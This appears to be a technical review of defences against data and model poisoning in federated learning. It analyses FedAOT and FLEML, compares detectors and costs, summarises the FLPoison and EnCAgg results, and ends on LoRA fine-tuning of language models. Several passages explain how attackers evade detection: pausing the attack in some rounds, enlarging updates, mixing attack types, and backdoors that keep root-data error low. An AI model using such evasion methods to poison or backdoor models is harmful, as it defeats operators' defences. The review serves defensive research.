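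The weighting idea comes from work on mislabelled training data. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a training example can have a large error either because its label is wrong or because it belongs to a rare class on which the model needs more training. They argued that determining which examples help requires a small, clean and unbiased dataset. A server has the same difficulty with clients whose updates look unusual.

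### One step of FedAOT

Each of the N clients starts with a weight of 1/N. In every round, the server combines what the clients send, ωᵢ, into a shared model W = Σᵢ kᵢωᵢ and measures that model's error L on root data. It then moves each weight against its gradient:

kᵢ ← kᵢ − η ∂L/∂kᵢ

Here η is the step size. Finally, the server divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose three clients have weights of 1/3, the step size is 0.1 and the gradients are −1, −1 and +1. More weight on either of the first two clients would lower the error, and more weight on the third would raise it. The step gives 0.433, 0.433 and 0.233. Dividing these by their sum, 1.1, gives new weights of 0.394, 0.394 and 0.212.

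By the chain rule, ∂L/∂kᵢ is the dot product of ωᵢ with the gradient of the error at W. A client therefore gains weight if its contribution points in a direction that lowers the error on root data. This dot product depends on the current shared model, so the same update could gain weight in one round and lose it in another.

Dividing by the sum can shift weight between clients that are equally useful. If three clients with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 all have a gradient of −1, the weights become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. If all three gradients are +1, they become 0.71, 0.29 and 0. This could easily happen if the server averages whole models, as the paper's diagram suggests, because all the gradients then share a component that reflects only the effect of scaling the entire model.

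Das and Sen recommend a softmax for difficult conditions. It keeps a separate score for each client and converts the scores to weights with exponentials, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. But their pseudocode applies the exponentials to the weights themselves, which would undo most of the learning. If two honest clients among 20 had weights of 0.5 each, one conversion would cut each weight to 0.08 and return 85% of the total to the other 18 clients. The experiments used plain division, so this problem does not affect their results.

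### Accuracy with up to 90% attackers

In the main test, malicious clients shifted every label by one, so images of a 3 were labeled 4 and images of a 9 were labeled 0. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. The table shows the shared model's accuracy under FedAOT.

| Attackers | MNIST | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.78% | 94.84% | 89.53% |
| 50% | 97.85% | 90.60% | 88.83% |
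| 70% | 98.19% | 88.22% | 88.90% |
| 80% | 97.08% | 92.24% | 87.97% |
| 90% | 97.77% | 91.66% | 88.46% |

Accuracy barely depends on the number of attackers. The KMNIST results fluctuate by several points, which looks like variation between runs, but Das and Sen do not report repeated runs.

FedAOT was compared with plain averaging, FoolsGold and the geometric median. When 20–30% of clients were attackers, the other three methods all had over 98% accuracy on MNIST and 88–90% on FashionMNIST, so FedAOT had little or no advantage. At 40%, plain averaging fell to 92.9% on MNIST, against 97.7% for FedAOT. At 70%, the other three methods all had accuracy below 2%.

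An accuracy below 2% is far worse than the 10% expected from guessing, because the shared model had learned the shifted labels almost perfectly. Honest and malicious clients each label the same images consistently, so without clean data the shared model learns the labels of the larger group. Root data make the malicious updates easy to detect, because a model trained on shifted labels gets nearly every root image wrong. This attack is therefore close to a best case for FedAOT.

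The baselines had no root data, so the comparison mainly shows that clean data help when most clients are malicious. FLTrust, which also uses root data, would have been a more informative baseline. Two of the three baselines were also poorly suited to this attack. With 40% attackers, the geometric median reached only about 88% accuracy on MNIST, less than plain averaging. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) offers a possible explanation. It proves that plain averaging is the optimal rule against label poisoning when clients' data differ enough, because false labels can distort an update only so much.

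Das and Sen do not describe how they divided the images among the clients, and they call for further tests on highly non-IID data. When 90% of the 20 clients are attackers, only two are honest. A model that learns almost entirely from those two could hardly reach 97.77% on MNIST unless they held a good mix of all ten digits between them.

### Weights as a detector

FedAOT has no published detection or false-alarm rate because it doesn't flag clients. A server could flag those whose weight falls below some fraction of an equal share. Das and Sen's plots of the weights of 20 clients on FashionMNIST after 30 epochs give an idea of how this would work. With 90% attackers, the two honest clients had nearly all the weight, so a threshold would have easily separated them from the attackers. With 50% attackers, the honest clients' weights had begun to exceed the attackers'. With 20%, all the weights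 were almost equal.

A detector based on these weights would therefore work best when attackers are a large majority. When they are few, as in most federations, it could miss nearly all of them. The likely reason is that four label-shifters among 20 clients hardly affect the combined model, so changing their weights hardly affects its error. The server could probably catch them by testing each client's model separately on the root data, where a model trained on shifted labels should do badly whatever the other clients send.

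Even a clearly low weight says only that a client's contribution did not help on the root data. An honest client with rare data can be in that position. Suppose its update lowers the error by 1 on each image of a rare class and raises it by 0.05 on every other image. If 2% of the root images show the rare class, the average change is

0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × 0.05 = +0.029

and the client tends to lose weight. If the share is 5%, the average change is −0.0025 and the client tends to gain. The update is the same in both cases, and the verdict depends on three more images in every hundred. *ScaleSFL* (2022) raises the same objection to an earlier defence that screened updates against a test set, which could reject honest clients because the set misrepresented their data.

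Better root data is difficult to collect because federated learning is used where data can't easily be pooled on a server. Das and Sen suggest public datasets, synthetic data or contributions from volunteers. Volunteers with rare data would be particularly valuable, but the server would have to trust them.

A backdoor update, by contrast, could keep its weight if the root data contain no triggered inputs. Das and Sen suggest that FedAOT could be extended to targeted attacks, but their experiments cover only label flipping.

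### When a trusted client turns malicious

FedAOT calculates new client weights after it has combined the updates and applies those weights in the next round. A client that turns malicious therefore still has its full weight in the first round of the attack.

The client's weight then falls by an amount that depends on the step size and the gradient. If the gradients in the three-client example stay the same, the third client's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.212, 0.102 and 0.002, and reaches zero at the fourth step. A client that had earned a weight of 0.8 would take seven steps to reach zero, and would still have a weight of 0.49 after two. The clients with the highest weights can do the most damage and take the longest to remove.

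In practice, an attacker's weight could fall much more slowly. Das and Sen advise a step size below the clients' learning rate, which was 0.001. With 20 clients, a step size of 0.001, a gradient of 1 for the attacker and gradients near zero for the rest, it would take about 50 rounds to reduce the attacker's weight from an equal share to zero. They also offer optional smoothing, which mixes each new weight with the old one to protect honest clients from brief penalties. If the old weight made up 90% of the mixture, the fall would take roughly ten times as long. They do not report the step size they used or test a client that switches between honest and malicious behavior during training.

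The server can avoid the one-round delay because it already has all the updates when it combines them. Ren and colleagues calculate the weights before updating the model. For each batch of training examples, their method starts all weights at zero, takes one step against the gradient, replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest. Applied to the three clients, this would give weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the same round. Because the method does not carry weights over between rounds, one unlucky round could exclude an honest client, but only until its update helped again.

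Theory suggests that the signal also weakens as training goes on. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of weighting for individual training examples in very wide networks. The weights of mislabelled examples first fall to zero and stay there until the model fits the clean dataset. Because each weight's gradient is proportional to the remaining error on the clean data, small approximation errors can then outweigh the signal, and the weights may drift up again.

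If the same applies to clients, the server's weights would hardly respond to an attacker that begins late. An attack that raises the error on root data would restore the signal, but only after damaging the model. A backdoor that keeps that error low might never restore it.

### Entropy as an anomaly score

In addition to usefulness, FLEML uses three quantities from information theory: von Neumann entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information. The abstract of *Entropy-guided meta-learning defense against data poisoning attacks in blockchain-assisted federated learning* (2026) and the description in the Saudi Digital Library name the system's components and main results but give no formulas or thresholds.

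Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. If the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1, their entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is zero when one share is 1 and highest when all shares are equal. Von Neumann entropy applies this formula to a matrix, using its eigenvalues as the shares.

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, show how to calculate it for a client's update. They take the update M to the model's last layer, which has one row per class, and form

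ρ = MMᵀ / Tr(MMᵀ)

where the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by it makes the eigenvalues of ρ add up to 1. Late in training, these eigenvalues roughly describe how the update is divided among the classes. An update spread evenly over ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, while one spread evenly over two classes has an entropy of 0.69.

Ukaye and colleagues use the score to reward useful clients, not to find attackers. On CIFAR-10, with five clients that held equal amounts of data but different numbers of classes, entropy-based weights had a correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy each client's model reached when trained alone. They argue that entropy can be used to recognise valuable updates that differ from the average, which similarity scores tend to penalise. But a client with only one or two classes still gets a low score, however rare and useful those classes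 are. A detector that flagged low entropy would therefore first flag the honest clients that any outlier detector is most likely to mistake for attackers.

Flagging high entropy has some support. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a filter that Park and colleagues designed to remove updates above an entropy threshold, after observing that these updates lowered test accuracy. In the version Ukaye and colleagues use, pure random noise would score high because it spreads almost evenly over all classes, and so would an honest client with a perfectly balanced dataset.

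Sign flipping does not change this score. If a client reverses its update and enlarges it fourfold, M becomes −4M and MMᵀ becomes 16MMᵀ. The trace also grows by a factor of 16, so ρ and its entropy stay the same.

FLEML's other two measures can compare one client with another. Mutual information is how much one quantity reveals about a second, and conditional entropy is how much uncertainty about the second remains once the first is known. For example, the two quantities could be the directions, up or down, in which two clients move each of many parameters, with each client moving half of them up.

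| Relation between the two clients | Mutual information | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| They always move a parameter the same way | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Their directions are unrelated | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| They always move it in opposite ways | 1 bit | 0 bits |

These measures expose a client that sends noise, because its update directions carry no information about the other clients' directions. But they cannot distinguish a client that agrees with the others from one that reverses every update, because a reversed update is just as informative. FLEML would therefore need something else to catch sign flipping, such as a comparison of directions or a weight based on the model's error. It may well have such a safeguard, since its abstract reports better accuracy under an untargeted attack, but the abstract doesn't name the attack.

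### From the blockchain to the weights

In FLEML, each client records a hash of its update on a blockchain, a shared record that participants can add to but not easily alter. The hash is a short code calculated from the update, and any change to the update would change the code. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, can therefore check that nobody has tampered with the update. The server then calculates entropy scores to find abnormal updates, and a meta-learning module sets the weights for combining the clients' updates.

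The blockchain is not used to judge whether an update is malicious. A client that poisons its own update and then commits it honestly will pass the check. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) makes this point about such systems in general, and proposes that clients test the combined updates themselves and vote on whether to accept them. For detection, the blockchain record is most useful after an update has been flagged, because it ties the update to the client that sent it and prevents the server from substituting another. According to the library's description, the blockchain removes the need for a trusted central server, but in the abstract a server still calculates the entropy.

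It is less clear how the scores and weights interact. The abstract reports a precision for detection, which implies that FLEML flags individual updates, but it also describes the entropy and weighting as one jointly optimised mechanism. If the server removes flagged updates before it sets the weights, it would exclude an honest client with unusual entropy, however useful its update. If entropy is only one input to the weights, that client could still influence the model if its update is useful. The second design would be better for clients with rare data, but it would make a flag less meaningful.

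### A precision of 92%

The abstract reports how much FLEML improved accuracy over plain averaging with non-IID data:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 23.14% | 10.25% | 1.12% |
| Label flipping | 16.15% | 8.06% | 8.55% |
| Backdoor | 18.53% | 14.66% | 5.19% |

Without the underlying accuracies, readers cannot tell whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. Plain averaging is also the weakest baseline. The backdoor row is surprising because an ordinary backdoor barely lowers accuracy, leaving little for a defense to recover. Either the attackers enlarged their updates enough to damage the whole model, or the reported accuracy includes triggered inputs. The abstract does not give the backdoor accuracy.

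FLEML also reduced communication by 30% on CIFAR-10 compared with *AntidoteFL* (2025), which is designed for federations that encrypt their updates. Encryption usually makes messages much larger. The reduction is unrelated to how well FLEML detects attackers.

The most relevant figure is 92% precision in detecting malicious updates, which means 8% of flags fell on honest clients. The abstract gives neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged only the most blatant attackers could have the same precision while missing most of the others.

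Precision sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate if the share of attackers is known. The abstract also omits this share, so the table below uses four possible values. The last column assumes the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when only one client in 100 is malicious.

| Attackers in the test | Highest possible false-alarm rate | Precision with one attacker among 100 |
|---|---|---|
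| 10% | 1.0% | 51% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 32% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 21% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 15% |

The false-alarm rate is highest if FLEML caught every attacker, and proportionally lower if it missed some. The last column does not depend on the detection rate. If 30% of the clients in the test were attackers, which is common in this field, about four in five flags would be wrong in a federation with one attacker among 100 clients. These false-alarm rates would still be respectable for non-IID data if the full experiments confirm them across all three attacks.

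### What the two systems learn

Whether FedAOT and FLEML count as meta-learning depends on the definition. In the strict sense, meta-learning means training across many tasks. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, also accept a broader sense, in which a system improves its own training on a single task by optimising an explicit outer objective. They count methods that learn weights for training examples as meta-learning.

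FedAOT fits only the broader definition of meta-learning. Its outer objective is the error on root data, and its single task is the current federation. It does not train on a range of attacks, and a new federation would start again from weights of 1/N. Its gradient calculation treats the clients' contributions as fixed, so it does not account for how they will train on the model they receive. Das and Sen's abstract fairly describes the framework as "metalearning-inspired". They also claim robustness in previously unseen scenarios, but FedAOT has no set of training attacks from which one could be held out as unseen.

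FLEML could come closer to the strict definition. Its abstract describes a learned weighting function, and the library's description adds that the weights depend on clients' past behaviour. Such a function could transfer to new clients and federations, whereas FedAOT's weights belong to particular clients. But neither description mentions training the function over many attacks, as the strict definition requires, or testing it on a withheld attack. The reported gains cover three attacks, with no indication of whether any of them was new to the system.

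## Time to detection, server cost and access to updates

FedAOT applies its new weights one round after the updates that prompted them, and whether that is fast enough depends on the attack. A few clients that flip labels do little harm in one round. In a model-replacement attack, however, a client enlarges its update until it outweighs all the others. Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta Federated Learning* that this can replace the shared model with the attacker's own. The server has to flag such an update before combining it with the rest, because afterward it can only repair the model.

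The server must have kept earlier versions of the model to repair it. According to *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, a successful untargeted attack forces a return to an earlier version at best and a complete restart at worst. After a backdoor attack, it may be unclear which versions are clean.

### How long each system takes

Most of the detectors flag an update in the round it arrives, although several first need a warm-up of up to 30 rounds. Sibai needs no warm-up because the server trains it before the federation starts.

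FLDetector reacts more slowly because it averages over ten rounds. If an attacker takes over an honest client and the client's share of the errors triples, the client's average after one round is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.2 times the usual level. The average takes five rounds to double. SMTFL, which scores clients in changing groups of three, is also slow, because an attacker has to lose several points before the server removes it.

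The meta-Stackelberg defence adapts over 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and it never flags any clients. If each round lasts ten minutes because some clients respond slowly, adaptation takes more than eight hours on MNIST and nearly 17 on CIFAR-10.

The table compares the main systems. "No attack training" means a system doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so every attack is new to it.

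| System | When it acts | What the server must see to judge a client | Clean data at the server | Tested on unseen attacks | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Same round | Its update | Public data | No attack training | No, only F1 |
| FREPD | Same round, after 5 | Its update | None | No attack training | No |
| FedNIA | Same round | Its model | None | No attack training | In one test |
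| GShield | Same round, after 5–15 | Its last-layer gradient | None | No attack training | No |
| SecureFed-AI | Same round, after 3 | Its update | None | No attack training | Yes, but inconsistent |
| FLDetector | Over about 10 rounds | Its updates over time | None | No attack training | Yes, by Dou and colleagues |
| FLANDERS | Same round, after 2 | Its models over time | None | No attack training | Only with a known number of attackers |
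| FL-LTD | Same round, after 1 | Its reported loss | None | No attack training | No |
| SafeFL | Same round, after 25–30 | Its model | None | No attack training | Yes, including without an attack |
| SMTFL | After several rounds | Sums from groups of three | Test data | No attack training | Yes |
| Han and colleagues' two-stage detector | Same round | Its model | None | No attack training | In one test |
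| Attack-adaptive aggregation | Same round | Its update | Data for simulations | Yes, another type | No |
| Quan and colleagues' classifier | Same round | Its update | 5% of the training data | Other backdoor triggers | At one setting |
| Sibai | Same round | Its model | Data for simulations | Not in the supplement | Yes, none found |
| Meta-Stackelberg | Adapts over 50–100 rounds | Its update | 100–200 images | Yes | Does not flag |
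| FedAOT | Next round | Its update | Validation data | No attack training | Does not flag |
| FLEML | Not stated | Its update | Not stated | Not stated | Precision only |

Attack-adaptive aggregation and the meta-Stackelberg defence are the only systems in the table known to have been trained on some types of attack and then tested on others. Neither has a reported false-alarm rate. SafeFL and SMTFL have the most complete false-alarm figures, but they don't learn from attacks.

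### Server cost

A detector's running time depends on the number of updates, n, and the number of parameters in each, d. Comparing every update with a single reference takes time proportional to dn, written O(dn). Krum and FLAME compare every update with every other, which takes O(dn²) time.

For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. With 100 clients, comparing each update with one reference takes about 1.1 billion subtractions. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of updates takes about 54 billion, or about 50 times as many. With 1,000 clients, comparing all the pairs takes about 500 times as many subtractions as comparing each update with the reference.

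Zhang and colleagues timed the defences in FLPoison, their 2025 benchmark, and compared each with plain averaging. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, for 300 rounds on evenly divided MNIST.

| Defence | Theoretical cost | Time relative to plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Krum and Multi-Krum | O(dn²) | 15–53 times |
| Median | O(dn) | 15–53 times |
| Auror | O(dn) | 194 times |
| DnC | O(m³), for m sampled parameters | 735 times |
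| FoolsGold | O(sn²), for s selected parameters | 1,634 times |
| DeepSight | O(dn²) | 1,710,000 times |

Auror clusters the clients' values for each parameter separately, while DnC looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most. DeepSight's reported running time is about a thousand times FoolsGold's. That figure may be a misprint, but DeepSight is certainly slow because it runs up to 20,000 random inputs through the models.

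Theoretical complexity predicts these times poorly. Krum and the median have running times in the same range, although only Krum compares pairs of updates. The formulas describe how the work grows but leave out how long each operation takes and how well the software uses the hardware.

Which defense is faster can differ between studies. In the Sibai supplement, FoolsGold took 0.17 seconds to process 20 models and Krum took 5.61 seconds. But in FLPoison, FoolsGold was at least 30 times slower than Krum. Auror took 12 hours in the Sibai supplement, probably because the model was much larger than LeNet-5 and Auror has to cluster every parameter.

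In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured only 0.30 seconds for Krum on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients. Their own defence, which runs several aggregation rules and keeps the result with the lowest error on 100 reference examples, took 1.33 seconds, even though it ran the rules one after another.

These times hardly matter for a few dozen clients, since Sibai's 5.27 seconds are less than 1% of a ten-minute round. They matter more in larger federations. If Sibai's time grows in proportion to the number of clients, it would need about 4.4 minutes for 1,000 clients. If Krum spent all of its 5.61 seconds comparing the 190 pairs among 20 clients, it would need about four hours to compare the 499,500 pairs among 1,000.

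Some systems also require a large one-time computation. SafeFL adjusts its synthetic dataset 5,000 to 10,000 times, and each adjustment simulates 15 training steps, so the server performs 75,000 to 150,000 steps and has to differentiate through them, as MAML does. The server does this after round 25 or 30, so the federation either waits or continues without the finished detector. After that, the server only has to run 100 examples through each client's model. FedAOT requires little extra computation throughout. According to *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, it adds one forward and backward pass on the validation data per round.

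### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison tests every combination of 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients take a single training step per round in one algorithm and train for longer in the other. All clients take part in every round.

The table gives averages for some of the defences. Attack success is like backdoor accuracy but also covers targeted label flipping.

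| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% |
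| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% |

FLTrust did best in all three columns, but it needs root data. DnC worked much better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. On MNIST, Krum greatly reduced the success of targeted attacks but was less accurate than plain averaging under untargeted ones.

Two outlier detectors, Auror and DeepSight, also did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10. When clients had uneven data and took one step per round, DeepSight's accuracy there was 23.6%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging. Discarding honest updates could explain this, but the benchmark measures only accuracy and attack success, not how often a detector catches malicious updates or discards honest ones.

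These measures miss false alarms. For example, Zhang and colleagues rank FLAME among the best defences, but it had the highest false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 in Dou and colleagues' attack-free test.

Crude attacks often did more damage than subtle ones. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defences was 71.2% without an attack. It fell to 50.3% when attackers sent random noise, 54.2% when they flipped signs, and 65.7% under Min-Max, an attack designed to keep malicious updates close to honest ones. Malicious updates can do less harm if they have to stay inconspicuous, so a detector that catches only blatant attacks can still prevent much of the damage.

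### Secure aggregation

All the systems in the table except FL-LTD and SMTFL need to inspect each client's individual update or model, which secure aggregation hides. In a simplified version of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, −1 and 4. A and B share the secret number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5. A sends 2 + 7 + 3 = 12, B sends −1 − 7 + 5 = −3, and C sends 4 − 3 − 5 = −4. The secret numbers cancel in the total, so it equals the sum of the true updates, 5. But the separate messages look random to the server, so scoring them is useless.

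Federations use secure aggregation because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. The meta-Stackelberg defence and AdaAggRL both have the server reconstruct images from clients' updates, so a federation that uses secure aggregation to prevent this couldn't use either defence as designed.

Meta Federated Learning (Meta-FL), which does not use meta-learning despite its name, is a compromise between hiding clients' updates and inspecting them. In each round, the server draws several groups of clients and runs secure aggregation separately within each group. It gets one sum per group and applies an ordinary defence, such as Krum or the median, to those sums.

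Aramoon and colleagues argue that this makes outliers easier to recognise because sums vary less than individual updates. If the updates in a population of P clients have variance σ² for some parameter, the average of a random group of c clients has variance

(σ² / c) × (P − c) / (P − 1)

For groups of five out of 150 clients, this is about a fifth of σ².

However, averaging also weakens the attacker's signal. Suppose honest values for a parameter have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker sends 5. On its own, that update is five standard deviations from the mean. In a group of five, it moves the average only to 1, which is about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean because group averages have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the attacker sends 25 to make up for the averaging, the group's average is 5, or about 11 standard deviations from the mean. Grouping therefore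 makes moderate attacks harder to detect, but an attacker who enlarges the update to compensate is easier to detect than one who sends 5 without grouping.

Aramoon and colleagues tested Meta-FL on traffic signs with 150 clients and on house numbers with 300. They compared six defences under backdoor attacks, with and without grouping. The attacks succeeded less often with grouping, and Krum benefited most. Larger groups also helped Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. But some of the improvement may come from dilution, and they reported no detection or false-alarm rates.

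The comparison also favours Meta-FL because the number of groups containing an attacker was the same as the number of individual attackers in the ordinary federation. When groups are formed at random, the share of groups containing an attacker is much larger than the share of clients that are malicious. If 10% of clients are malicious, a group of five has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 15 has a 79% chance. With groups of 15, most of the sums would be poisoned, and defences that rely on an honest majority could fail. With 1% attackers, the chances are 5% and 14%, so grouping is better suited to federations with few attackers.

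Flagging a group doesn't identify the attacker in it. If the server discards a group of five that contains one attacker, it also loses four honest updates. SMTFL addresses this by changing the groups and scoring clients. However, the grouping weakens privacy, because in a group of three, two members that cooperate with the server can subtract their own updates from the total and expose the third.

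### Attackers in tests and in deployments

Experimenters usually make a large share of clients malicious. The share was 30% in SafeFL's main tests, 45% in Sibai's and up to 90% in FedAOT's. How plausible these shares are depends on the federation. An attacker who takes over two of ten hospitals controls 20% of the clients, but controlling the same share of a million phones would require taking over 200,000 of them. Dou and colleagues also allow for fake clients, which could be cheaper than compromised phones if the federation doesn't check who joins. When attackers are rarer, a larger share of flags fall on honest clients.

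Yue and colleagues point out that many attacks assume detailed knowledge of honest clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule, and that some recent studies therefore consider the danger overstated. But attackers who know how a detector works can lower its detection rate.

Tests also tend to keep the attack constant, but a real attacker can pause. If a client poisons its update in only half of the rounds, a ten-round average includes about five honest rounds, which makes the client look less suspicious. Detectors that judge each round separately don't have this problem, but those that split clients into two groups can raise false alarms in rounds when all the attackers pause.

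*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this kind of attack, with each malicious client deciding in every round whether to poison its update or send an honest one. EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It reduces all updates to two dimensions with PCA and uses the distance between two of the known honest clients to decide how close updates must be to belong to the same cluster. It then looks for the cluster that contains the known honest clients or is nearest to them.

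Honest clients with unusual data may lie outside that cluster, so EnCAgg generates artificial points around the cluster's edge and clusters again. If these points close the gap to an honest outlier, the server readmits that client.

The table shows the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. LIE is an attack that makes small, coordinated changes, and FLGuardian is a defence that clusters the updates layer by layer.

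| Defence | LIE, 10% attackers | Min-Max, 10% attackers | LIE, 60% attackers | Min-Max, 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

EnCAgg was only slightly better than FLGuardian with 10% attackers, but with 60% it was the only defence that still worked against these two attacks. Without any attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6%, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging.

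The known honest clients are a considerable advantage, though. The CIFAR-10 federation had 20 clients, so with 60% attackers only eight were honest, and EnCAgg's definition allows the server to know two to four of them. The comparison doesn't include a server that simply averages those known clients and ignores everyone else. That server would probably be less accurate because it would have much less data, but testing it would show how much the clustering adds. The artificial points seem to add little, since performance fell by only about 0.1 points without them in a news-recommendation test with 10% attackers.

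EnCAgg discards updates in every round, so its false-alarm rate would be easy to calculate, but the experiments report only the shared model's performance. A hospital network might be able to vouch for a few members, but this would be harder for the operator of a phone federation.

Yue and colleagues tested a different kind of change, in which attackers switched methods between rounds or two groups used different methods at once. FreqFed withstood two attacks separately but failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other. But combining attacks did not always make them stronger. Another defence lost less accuracy under two combinations than under one of the attacks alone. Yue and colleagues' hybrid defence stayed robust in these tests by choosing among several rules, but it does not identify attackers.

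### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Updates to large language models are harder for a server to inspect because of their size. A full update to a model with seven billion two-byte parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. A hundred clients would send 1.4 terabytes per round, and the server would have to read all of it even to compute an O(dn) score.

Clients can avoid this by training only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

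The smaller updates take less computation to check, but they can cause false alarms. Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both equal 6, so two honest clients could make the same change to the model and still send quite different matrices B and A. A detector that compares B and A separately might flag one of these clients. It should compare the products BA instead.

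Most of the tests on text described so far involve classifying or ranking it. Spectral, attack-adaptive aggregation and SecureFed-AI classified short texts, such as film reviews, by sentiment, and EnCAgg ranked news articles. An image classifier's last layer may have ten rows, one per class, while that of a language model has one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. This difference matters for detectors such as GShield that examine the last layer. An honest client that writes in a rare language could change rows that hardly any other client changes, and so look like an outlier.

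Khan and colleagues' SABRE-FL is closer to this setting because its clients adapt a large pre-trained model, but they tested it only on images. A similar detector could examine text embeddings, though clients would have to send the server information derived directly from their private texts.
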